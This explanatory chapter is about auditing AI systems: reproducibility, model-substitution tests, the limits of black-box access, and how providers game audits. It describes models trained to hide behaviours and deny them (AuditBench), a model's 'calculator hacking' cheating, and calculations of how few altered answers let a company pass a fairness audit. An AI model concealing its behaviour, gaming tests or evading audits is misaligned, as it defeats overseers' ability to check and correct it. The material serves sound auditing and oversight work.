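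In a follow-up test, the auditor sends the same inputs to a later version of the model to see whether its behaviour has changed. A regulator might do this after a company has promised to fix a biased tool that screens applicants. The main danger is that the company has trained the new version on the old inputs, in which case a better result may not carry over to real applicants.

In a replication with a new design, researchers test the same claim with different names, profiles or prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran did this when they looked for Lukk's reversal between ratings and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. A replication needs a precise claim. "The model is biased against Black applicants" is too vague, because a second team could find the opposite on another task without contradicting the first.

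A retest shows that a tool's results have changed only if the difference between the old and new results is larger than the margin of error on that difference. Suppose a tool's race gap was 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 0.8, and a smaller follow-up test finds a gap of 1.2 points, with a margin of 1.3. The gap fell by 0.8 points, but if the samples are independent, the margin of error on that change is √(0.8² + 1.3²), or about 1.5, so the data don't show that anything changed. They wouldn't support an announcement by the company that it had removed the bias, even though only the first gap is statistically significant.

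### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ [exp(*z*₁ ÷ *T*) + exp(*z*₂ ÷ *T*) + …]

Here *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. If "yes" scores 2, "no" scores 1 and no other token is plausible, the model answers "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at a temperature of zero, and the software picks the token with the highest score instead.

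Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary slightly. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. If a machine kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 would give 101. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the order of addition can change with the number of requests, the chip or the software version. When "yes" and "no" are almost tied, a tiny difference in scores can reverse the answer. In a longer answer, one changed token can alter everything after it.

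Rounding differences matter for paired tests because they could change the decision on borderline applications, where a different name could also change it. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but a seed doesn't fix the rounding. An auditor should send some identical requests several times, on different days, and report how often the answer changes.

The provider's set-up can have much larger effects, as Young and Matthews found when they moved a model from their own machine to an online service. One common difference between set-ups is quantisation, storing a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing costs. An outside auditor may have no control over such choices.

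A company can also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Many model names are aliases for the newest version, so two auditors who used the same name a month apart may have tested different models. Auditors can avoid this by testing a pinned version, which is a fixed, identified version that can be queried again later. Even with a pinned model, the vendor of a hiring product may change the model's instructions, or the employer may change the cut-off score. The auditor should therefore ask the company to preserve the whole configuration until the period for challenging the audit has ended. Without that configuration, an expert can recheck the calculations from saved responses but can't put new questions to the system that was audited.

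### Checking which model answered

An interface may also serve a different model from the one it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider could substitute a smaller or quantised model to save money, or reroute requests when its servers are busy. An auditor who missed the switch would attribute one model's behaviour to another.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could usually name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed even the family name they gave. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a model from its writing. In earlier research, this approach had distinguished different models about 98% of the time, but the accuracy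 of their classifiers in telling original models from 8-bit quantised versions was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing.

Statistical tests compare the service's responses with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether the two samples of text could have come from the same distribution. One version of the test measures how often two responses have the same character or token in the same position. It needs only text, but a provider can weaken it by mixing models. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's responses with those of a quantised version, the test did no better than chance.

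*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the trusted copy more fully. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once and runs the same prompt 100 times on the copy. The auditor then uses the copy to score every response. At each step, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the response. A response made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score.

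For each prompt, the auditor finds where the service's score falls among the copy's *m* scores:

*r* = (copy's scores below the service's + *U* × copy's scores tied with it) ÷ *m*

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's response scores higher than 83 of the copy's 100 responses and ties with none, *r* is 0.83. If the two models are the same, the values of *r* should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the values bunch together, the service's responses are unusual for the named model.

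The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is. With the *n* values sorted from smallest to largest, it is:

*W* = 1 ÷ (12*n*) + the sum over all *i* of [(2*i* − 1) ÷ (2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

Four prompts are too few for a real audit but enough to show the calculation. If the values are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the test compares them with the evenly spaced values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The squared differences add up to 0.59, and the first term adds 0.02, so *W* is 0.61. If the models were identical, *W* would exceed roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would conclude that they differ.

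Zhu and colleagues measured the test's chance of detecting a substitution, averaged over shares of replaced responses from none to all. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three small models, and about 5%, the test's false-alarm rate, for 8-bit versions of two of those models. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were easier to detect, at 86% to 90%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried live services. Llama 3.2 3B differed from the local copy in 96% of trials through one provider and 99% through another. But a difference doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. The earlier text-comparison test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, which they traced to a missing space at the start of each response. With the space restored, that test flagged the model in 21% of trials. The rank-based test, which ignores such formatting, had flagged it in 19%.

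Because the rank-based test needs a trusted copy, it works only for models whose weights anyone can download. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider who knew the method and rerouted suspicious prompts. For a closed model, an auditor can save responses on the day of the audit and compare them with later ones. A match suggests that the system still behaves as it did then, but is not evidence that the provider was running the named model on that day. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, secure hardware that can prove which model it ran. The provider has to install them, so a regulator might need to make them a condition of the audit.

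### When researchers repeated audits of TikTok

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, show how hard it can be to repeat an audit when the original auditors left an incomplete record. They reran experiments from two studies of how TikTok personalises its video feed (Boeker and Urman, 2022; Vombatkere and colleagues, 2024) and used measures from a third (Mousavi and colleagues, 2024). The work took about nine person-months over five months.

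The experiments resemble paired tests. Two automated accounts each scrolled through 250 videos per session for four sessions. The accounts differed in one respect, such as their location or whether they liked certain videos, and the researchers compared the feeds that TikTok showed each account.

Some obstacles came from the earlier studies. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, including the description of its database, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video, and in places the code didn't match the paper. Without the videos the original accounts had seen, Mosnar and colleagues couldn't tell whether later differences came from the algorithm or from the videos available. They also found a design flaw that led some accounts to watch the videos they were supposed to be interested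 in for less time than the others.

TikTok had changed too. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and its web page structure changed several times during the study. A sports event that had defined the interests of some original accounts was long over. TikTok banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers gave up testing there.

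The table compares the main findings.

| Question | Earlier studies | Repeat in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | 35% | 10% |
| Which action affects the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching videos for longer |
| Does watching more than 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, when the account watched it four times over |
| What share of videos matches the account's interests? | 30% to 50% | About 36% |

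The new ranking of actions is weak evidence. Extra watching reduced the similarity between the two accounts' feeds by only 1% to 2%, and most experiments used a single pair of accounts. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, so the recommendation system may never have registered them. The results also depended on how similarity was measured. With a strict measure, feeds in different countries mostly had about a tenth as much in common as feeds within the United States. With a lenient measure, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

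Several of these problems don't arise with language models. An auditor who uses a programming interface doesn't depend on the layout of a web page, and can send the same prompts years later without waiting for the right videos to appear. Models that search the web are an exception, because their answers depend on pages that change.

An auditor of a hiring tool should also publish working code with the description of the test, and keep the system's outputs. Just as the likes and follows were missing, an applicant's name may never reach the model, perhaps because the software deletes it first. A null result would then not show how the model treats names. If two reasonable measures lead to different conclusions, the auditor should report both.

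### What the record should contain

The table sets out what another party needs in order to check a behavioural test, with the objection that each item helps to settle.

| Item | What the auditor should keep | Objection it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Question and threshold | The claim, planned comparisons and decision rule, with proof of their date | The auditor chose the question after seeing the answer |
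| Version and date | The pinned version, product configuration, times of testing and any identity check | The test covered a different system |
| Prompts and settings | The full text of every input, hidden instructions, temperature, seed and length limit | The wording caused the result |
| Sampling method | The source of the profiles and names, how the auditor assigned them and the number of repeats | The auditor picked favourable cases |
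| Raw responses | Every response, including refusals, errors and retries | The software misread the answers |
| Exclusions | Each case removed and the rule that removed it | The missing cases would have changed the result |
| Analysis code | The code and the versions of the software it used | The calculations are wrong |
| Deviations | Each change to the plan, its date, the reason and its effect | The auditor adjusted the test until it gave the desired result |
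| Access | What the company provided, refused or restricted | The company steered the auditor away from problems |
| Independence | Who paid, who chose the test and who could edit or block the report | The auditor had an interest in the outcome |

Before collecting data, the auditor needs to record the plan where nobody can alter it unnoticed, such as in a public registry. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. If the plan must stay confidential, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the plan can recalculate the code and check that it matches, because changing even one letter would produce a different code.

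Raw responses matter because a summary doesn't show how each one was coded. If a model replies "Yes, provided her references are good", a program may record "yes", "no" or an error. Errors matter especially in a paired test, because if the service fails more often on one group's applications and the auditor drops the failures, the gap in the remaining pairs may be misleading. An opposing expert with the full responses can recode them and check whether the finding still holds.

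Some records can't be made public, because real applications contain personal data and a vendor will want to protect its instructions. The auditor can give these records to the other side's expert under a confidentiality agreement, but a company may claim legal privilege over the records of its own tests.

### How current guidance compares

On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31, and in early December NIST's news from the centre that wrote the draft still listed no final version. In AI 800-3, a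 companion document on the analysis, NIST recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their figures, and demonstrates one on results from 22 language models.

Nine countries and the European Union have agreed on similar advice through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and is written for outside evaluators. It recommends that they define what they are measuring before they start, and check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. If they revise a prompt or scoring guide, they should record the revision, the reason for it, and how the results changed.

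An auditor looking for discrimination should apply that last piece of advice more strictly. The guidance mainly concerns capability, where it makes sense to improve a prompt until the model performs at its best. It excludes paired tests and other propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Revising the prompt until a racial gap appears, or disappears, would let the auditor choose the result. Any prompt revised this way needs a new test on applications that weren't used in the revision.

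*Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, proposes a standard summary of the circumstances of an audit: who the auditors were, what they covered, how they worked, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. Most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest. The summary complements the test record but can't replace it, because it doesn't contain the data needed to recalculate a gap.

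International standards supply older and more general rules. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under conditions close to the original. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, which covers software test documentation, provides templates for plans, logs and final reports, including a place to record deviations from the plan. A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, applies the 29119 series to AI. To meet the laboratory standard's aim when testing a language model, an auditor would have to record details its drafters didn't have in mind, such as hidden instructions and the temperature setting.

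### Publishing the test without spoiling it

Publishing every test item makes an audit easy to check, but it also lets the items enter the training data of later models. The International Network warns that a model trained on a benchmark's content, or even its format, may score higher than it would on unseen questions. In a paired test, a model might learn to treat the published names equally but still treat applicants differently based on other names. A follow-up test using the published names would then show an improvement that applicants with other names would not experience.

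One answer is to keep the test set secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in its AI Technology Evaluation programme. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes four phases, the first limited to a small number of outside models and tasks. NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results because they rest on few datasets.

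Sealing a test creates a problem for accountability, because a company can't contest a test it isn't allowed to see. With escrow, an independent body holds the test items, responses and code, and releases them to both sides' experts if there is a dispute. The auditor publishes a hash of the sealed files at the start, so the experts can later confirm that nobody has changed them.

A sealed test set loses some of its secrecy the first time an auditor uses it on a hosted model, because the prompts reach the company's servers and may end up in logs and then in training data. The auditor can ask for a contract that forbids the company from keeping the prompts or training on them, or can run the model on hardware the company doesn't control. If neither is possible, it is safer to assume the prompts are no longer secret and write new ones for the next audit.

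A practical compromise is to publish the code, the rules for building the pairs and a sample of the pairs, and to keep the rest sealed. Other researchers can then criticise the design and build their own version. The auditor can also compare results on the published and sealed pairs in a follow-up test. Suppose the original gap was about 2 points on both, and a later version of the model shows a gap of 0.2 points on the published pairs and 1.8 on the sealed ones. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the company has probably trained its model on the published pairs, intentionally or not, and the regulator should rely on the sealed ones.

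## What querying a model from outside cannot show

A black-box test can miss failures that are rare or that arise only in situations the auditor didn't try, even if the company is honest, leaves its system unchanged for the audit and answers every query the auditor sends. When the test does find a failure, the outputs often don't reveal the cause.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

An auditor gives a tool 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. By the same calculation as in a responsiveness audit, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the calculation simplifies to:

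upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the tool would fail about 1,000 times in a million decisions. To show that it would fail no more than about ten times, the auditor would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change someone's mind. On a test of 520 prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. By Kaur's formula, an auditor would need about 4,600 prompts without a failure to favour the lower of those two rates by a factor of ten.

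A test that better distinguishes safe from unsafe models can provide more evidence than a larger test. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, that result provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails.

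Auditors can also extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They used the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to predict the highest in a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probabilities from the model's scores for each token, which an auditor with only black-box access can't see. Such an auditor can instead sample many answers to each query, but this takes much more computation.

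### Test cases that differ from real ones

The 3 ÷ *n* rule holds only if the auditor draws the test cases from the same population as the cases the model handles in use. Finding no failures in 3,000 applications for office jobs gives no upper bound on the failure rate for warehouse job applications.

Even a representative sample can miss a small group. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects everyone with a particular foreign qualification, and one applicant in 10,000 has it. A random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including none of them, yet the tool would reject about 100 such people in a million applicants. An auditor who suspected the problem could test for it with a few applications that list the qualification.

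*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't always help. If a model behaves differently only in a context that testers rarely sample, and its other answers contain no hint of this, those answers can't guide the auditor towards that context. In the paper's mathematical framework, examining the model's internals overcomes this limit. The theorem describes a worst case, and real systems' answers may well contain hints.

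Realistic inputs make tests much better at predicting how a model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in anonymised ChatGPT conversations, then checked predictions based on those replies against the model's behaviour after release. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests that used deliberately difficult prompts. Outside auditors don't have the company's conversations, but public collections of chats also gave useful, though weaker, predictions.

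Their largest error for GPT-5.4 came instead from the test environment, which didn't reproduce the product's closely enough, even though the conversations were real. They predicted that a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking" would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They estimate that with a closer match, no prediction for that model would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

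### The model and the product around it

How much a model's bias affects applicants can depend on the cut-off score the employer sets. Suppose a model gives whole-number scores and rates every woman's application one point below an identical application from a man. An auditor tests 1,000 such pairs. The two applications in a pair will receive different decisions only if the man's scores exactly the cut-off. If 60 of the men's applications score exactly 70 and five score exactly 50, the gap between men's and women's pass rates is 6 percentage points with a cut-off of 70 but only 0.5 points with a cut-off of 50. An auditor who doesn't know the employer's cut-off can't tell how many women the one-point difference excludes.

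Filters create the opposite problem, because they may hide a fault in the model when an auditor tests the whole product. If a filter blocks offensive replies, the auditor will see none, but another customer might use the same model without the filter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its instructions forbid an answer. They want companies to disclose those instructions, the tools available to the model, its sampling settings and the thresholds of its filters. Letting evaluators switch the filters off would also help separate the two explanations.

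Human reviewers are harder to test. A recruiter may correct the tool's mistakes, add new ones or approve whatever it recommends. The auditor can't find out which of these happens by querying the model, and needs records of both the tool's recommendation and the final decision.

### Causes that outputs do not identify

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes a hypothetical AI assistant at a financial advice firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The same bad advice could come from false examples planted in its training data, a false entry planted in the documents it consults, hidden instructions in a client's message, or a developer's update to the model.

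Three investigators could reach different conclusions about this case. The firm has the logs, prompts and stored documents, so it can look for a planted entry and replay parts of the incident. The developer can check whether the training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who has only inputs and outputs can show that the advice was harmful, but has to infer the cause, with much less confidence, from further queries or a substitute model.

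Outputs also reveal little about what a company knew or intended. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use Facebook as an example. Around 2017, its ranking formula weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. Its own data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider might have noticed more angry posts in the feed, but would have needed internal documents to learn about the weighting and the company's findings.

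### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that these limits are too serious for an audit to rely on queries alone. No auditor can try every input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. Changing inputs to explain a decision often fails to identify its real cause. A developer given only a list of bad outputs can do little except train the model on those examples, which may leave the underlying fault in place.

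White-box access would let the auditor calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor could also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether an ability the developer had suppressed returns.

Internal evidence can also support a claim that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Queries can reveal examples of this but can't establish that there are none. The auditor would have stronger evidence that there are none if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. A classifier that could tell wouldn't prove that the chatbot tailors its answers, since a model may represent a user's politics without acting on them.

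Casper and colleagues call access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. These materials help an auditor decide what to test. For example, if the people who supplied the training examples were not representative of the population, the auditor can look for biases they probably introduced. Companies worry that such access would expose trade secrets, so Casper and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces or supervised work at the company's offices.

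Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) reply in *Fade to grey* that outside auditors rarely choose black-box access; it is usually all they can get. They also warn that a method designed around one model's internals may not work on the next. Deeper access makes auditors rely more on what the company discloses, so Le Merrer and Tredan want legal means of checking those disclosures.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

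Cen and Alur instead ask what access an auditor cannot do without. Training data alone is not enough, because developers can use the same data to build models that behave quite differently. The training procedure alone is not enough either, nor is the model's design without its weights. An auditor can learn how a particular system behaves only by testing the trained model, and black-box access is the least intrusive way to do that.

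Black-box results also have advantages as evidence. They concern the system itself, so the company can't dismiss them as speculation about what its training data might have produced. The auditor can test the system before release and on situations that haven't yet arisen. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, so a regulator can compare competing products and repeat the test after a redesign.

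The two papers have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, and Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions, show whether it followed good practice or always provide what an injured person needs to seek redress. Both would add other kinds of access when an audit's purpose requires it. But Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

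Much of this difference comes from the claims they consider. Casper and colleagues focus largely on rare and severe failures, which are hard to rule out by querying a model. Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, which requires auditors to calculate impact ratios. These are simple rates, so an auditor who knows the mix of applicants may need only black-box access to estimate them.

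### What auditors find with different access

Recent experiments partly support both sides. Goyal and colleagues found that, for small classifiers, more queries can improve an estimate of a group gap more than access to the internals does. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, found cases where a standard black-box test suggested little bias but a white-box test suggested much more. For the white-box test, they identified a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to gender or race. They could then shift the activations along the gender direction to make the model process an application as more masculine or feminine without changing the text.

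In one task, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were bad credit risks. Changing the stated gender altered the average predicted risk by only 0.7 percentage points. The white-box test gave a sensitivity score of 5.1. This score measures how quickly the prediction changes as the gender signal gets stronger, so the two figures are not on the same scale. In both tests, the model rated men as worse risks.

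Cyberey and colleagues then ran another black-box test, which replaced the stated gender with a first name. With names given almost exclusively to one sex, the gap was 4.3 points. These better-chosen inputs exposed a bias that the first black-box test had missed. The name test is probably stronger evidence in court because it uses applications that a real person could submit, but the white-box result would have given an auditor good reason to run it.

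White-box measurements can be imprecise too. When the legal model Saul-7B judged defendants from samples of their speech, its racial sensitivity score for convictions was 19.7 with one version of the white-box test and 4.6 with another. The black-box results varied even more. Changing the dialect raised the conviction rate for Black speakers by 2.9 points, while stating the speaker's race lowered it by 14.7.

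In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether deeper access helps an auditor discover an unknown problem. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. These tools used a second AI system to generate varied prompts, for example by writing the start of the model's reply.

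White-box tools helped with only some of the models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. The agent often struggled to interpret the tools' output, so a skilled human might have learned more from them. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted the behaviours deliberately, and problems that arise in normal training may be harder or easier to find.

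Some auditors can't query the system at all and must work from data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicted reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. The model disadvantaged Black people by about 7 percentage points. When auditors had the model's predictions for 1,000 people, it appeared to disadvantage White people instead in more than 10% of samples. With 500 people, this happened in 25% of samples. Auditors who had no predictions and had to build their own copy of the model needed about 2.6 times as much data for reliable results.

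Counts of a system's correct and incorrect predictions for each group can be enough to support a narrow claim. Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2021 investigation of the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could not query the system and had only these counts, but they served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

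### Matching the claim to the access

Auditors should also record how much time they had. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An auditor with a week may be able to run existing tests but not design new ones for the system.

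The table shows the least access that could support some common claims if the company is honest.

| Claim | Least access that can support it |
|---|---|
| The tool selects one group less often than another | Counts of applicants and favourable decisions for each group |
| Changing a name changes the tool's decisions | Black-box access to a pinned version |
| The failure rate in normal use is below a stated limit | Black-box access and a large random sample of realistic cases |
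| The product as a whole treats applicants differently because of their names | Black-box access to the complete product with the employer's settings, plus a test of any human reviewers |
| The filter, and not the model, prevents harmful answers | Black-box access with the filter on and off |
| A false document or hidden instruction caused a past decision | Logs, prompts and stored documents from the time |
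| The training data caused the bias | The training data, and the ability to examine or retrain the model |
| The company knew about the problem | Internal documents or testimony |
| The system will never fail in a particular way | For a large language model, no access is currently enough, though white-box access can strengthen the evidence |

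## Audits in which the company can recognise the test

A black-box test shows how a system treats ordinary users only if the company handles the auditor's queries like everyone else's. In an announced audit, the company usually knows when the queries will come, and they often arrive through a dedicated interface or account. The company can fix the cases being tested and leave the rest of the service unchanged. This is not necessarily fraud, because a team preparing for an inspection may just be fixing the problems it expects the inspector to look for.

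A company can run the named model and still change some of its answers, so checking the model's identity doesn't solve this problem. The problem is also separate from whether the model itself recognises a test.

### Meta's ad library in Japan

In 2024, Japanese regulators were concerned about a flood of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Internal documents that Reuters reviewed show that Meta knew the regulators were judging its progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms (Reuters investigation, reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025).

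Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and in the last four days of the campaign they found none. Japan did not impose the verification rule. According to the documents, Meta aimed to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", and it later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States and Europe.

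Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because Meta removes them from its platforms too. He said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year.

Both accounts can be true. The searches did some good because they got ads deleted. But once Meta had cleaned up the results of particular searches, those results were poor evidence about all the other ads. The regulators could have learned more by trying search terms nobody had used before and by collecting the ads that ordinary users saw.

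ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that on December 3 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over its handling of scam ads. Meta rejected the findings, which do not concern the library searches.

### How few answers can change a verdict

Many fairness audits compare two groups' rates of favourable decisions and pass the system if the gap is within a tolerance. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers a company would have to change to pass such an audit. If *d* is the true gap in the audit set, *ε* is the tolerance and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group, the number of changed answers *m* must be at least:

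*m* ≥ (|*d*| − *ε*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ, rounded up to a whole number

Changing one person's decision moves the rate for that person's group by one divided by the group's size, so a change in the smaller group has the most effect.

Suppose an audit set contains 200 men and 200 women, and the largest allowed gap between their acceptance rates is 0.10. The tool accepts 100 of the men and 78 of the women, a gap of 0.11. If the company reports two of the rejected women as accepted, the gap falls to 0.10 and the tool passes. With 360 men and 40 women, one changed answer could hide the same excess, because each woman makes up a larger share of her group. Auditors can make manipulation harder by including equal numbers from each group.

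### Check queries

An auditor can mix in check queries, which are cases where the auditor already knows what the ordinary service answers. The company gives itself away if it changes the answer to any of them. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of this as:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *qm* ÷ *n*)ᵏ

Here *n* is the number of queries in the audit set, *m* is the number of answers the company changes, *k* is the number of check queries and *q* is the probability that the company can't distinguish a check query from the other queries. This probability is 1 if the check queries are perfectly disguised and 0 if the company recognises them all.

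If an audit of 400 queries includes 20 perfectly disguised check queries and the company changes two answers, the auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting this (1 − 0.995²⁰). If the company changes 20 answers, which in a balanced set could hide an excess gap of 0.10, the chance is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Check queries are therefore much better at exposing large manipulations than small ones. To have a 95% chance of catching just two changes, the auditor would need to know the true answers to more than 300 of the 400 queries.

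Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers from the company's public service or from crowd workers. Crowd workers are the weaker source because they can judge what the answer should be but not what the service returns, so a mismatch might be a model error rather than manipulation. With a language model, the auditor should also send each check query to the public service several times before treating a different answer as evidence of manipulation.

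### Comparing the audit with the public service

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) study "fairwashing", which means making a system look fairer than it is. They prove that an auditor who sees only the audit interface can't distinguish well-chosen false answers from those of a fair model, however many queries the auditor sends. They propose systematically comparing the audit interface with the service that the public uses.

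The company has to provide the audit interface but doesn't have to help with the comparison. But the method assumes that the company can't recognise the auditor among its ordinary users.

The two sources rarely match exactly. A hiring tool's audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public application form accepts only a résumé. The auditor could infer gender from first names, and a simple rule based on the last letter was right for 94.2% of the French names in the study. With that error rate, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The chance of more than 12 would be below 5%, so a count above 12 would suggest that the two interfaces give different answers.

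Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated an audit of a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The model's impact ratio for women was 0.24. The simulated company made the model look fair by changing 32% of the women's unfavourable results on the audit interface. An auditor who spent 127 of 750 queries on comparisons detected this 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, the auditor detected it every time but had fewer queries left to measure the gap between women and men.

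The auditor needs an independent estimate of how often the matching fails. If the company persuaded the auditor that the matching fails 20% of the time, 25 mismatches in 127 comparisons would look normal.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite an example of such differences in practice: during the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's and Meta's procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. As with checks of a model's identity, a mismatch may come from a technical fault. Auditors also cannot compare interfaces when a system has no public one, such as a screening tool whose scores only the employer sees.

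### Private reference data

An auditor who can't reach the public service may still know roughly what a competent model would answer. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects a private set of cases with known outcomes and counts how often the company's answers differ from those outcomes. The company only has to answer the queries. If its answers differ more often than unaltered answers would, the auditor concludes that the company has altered them.

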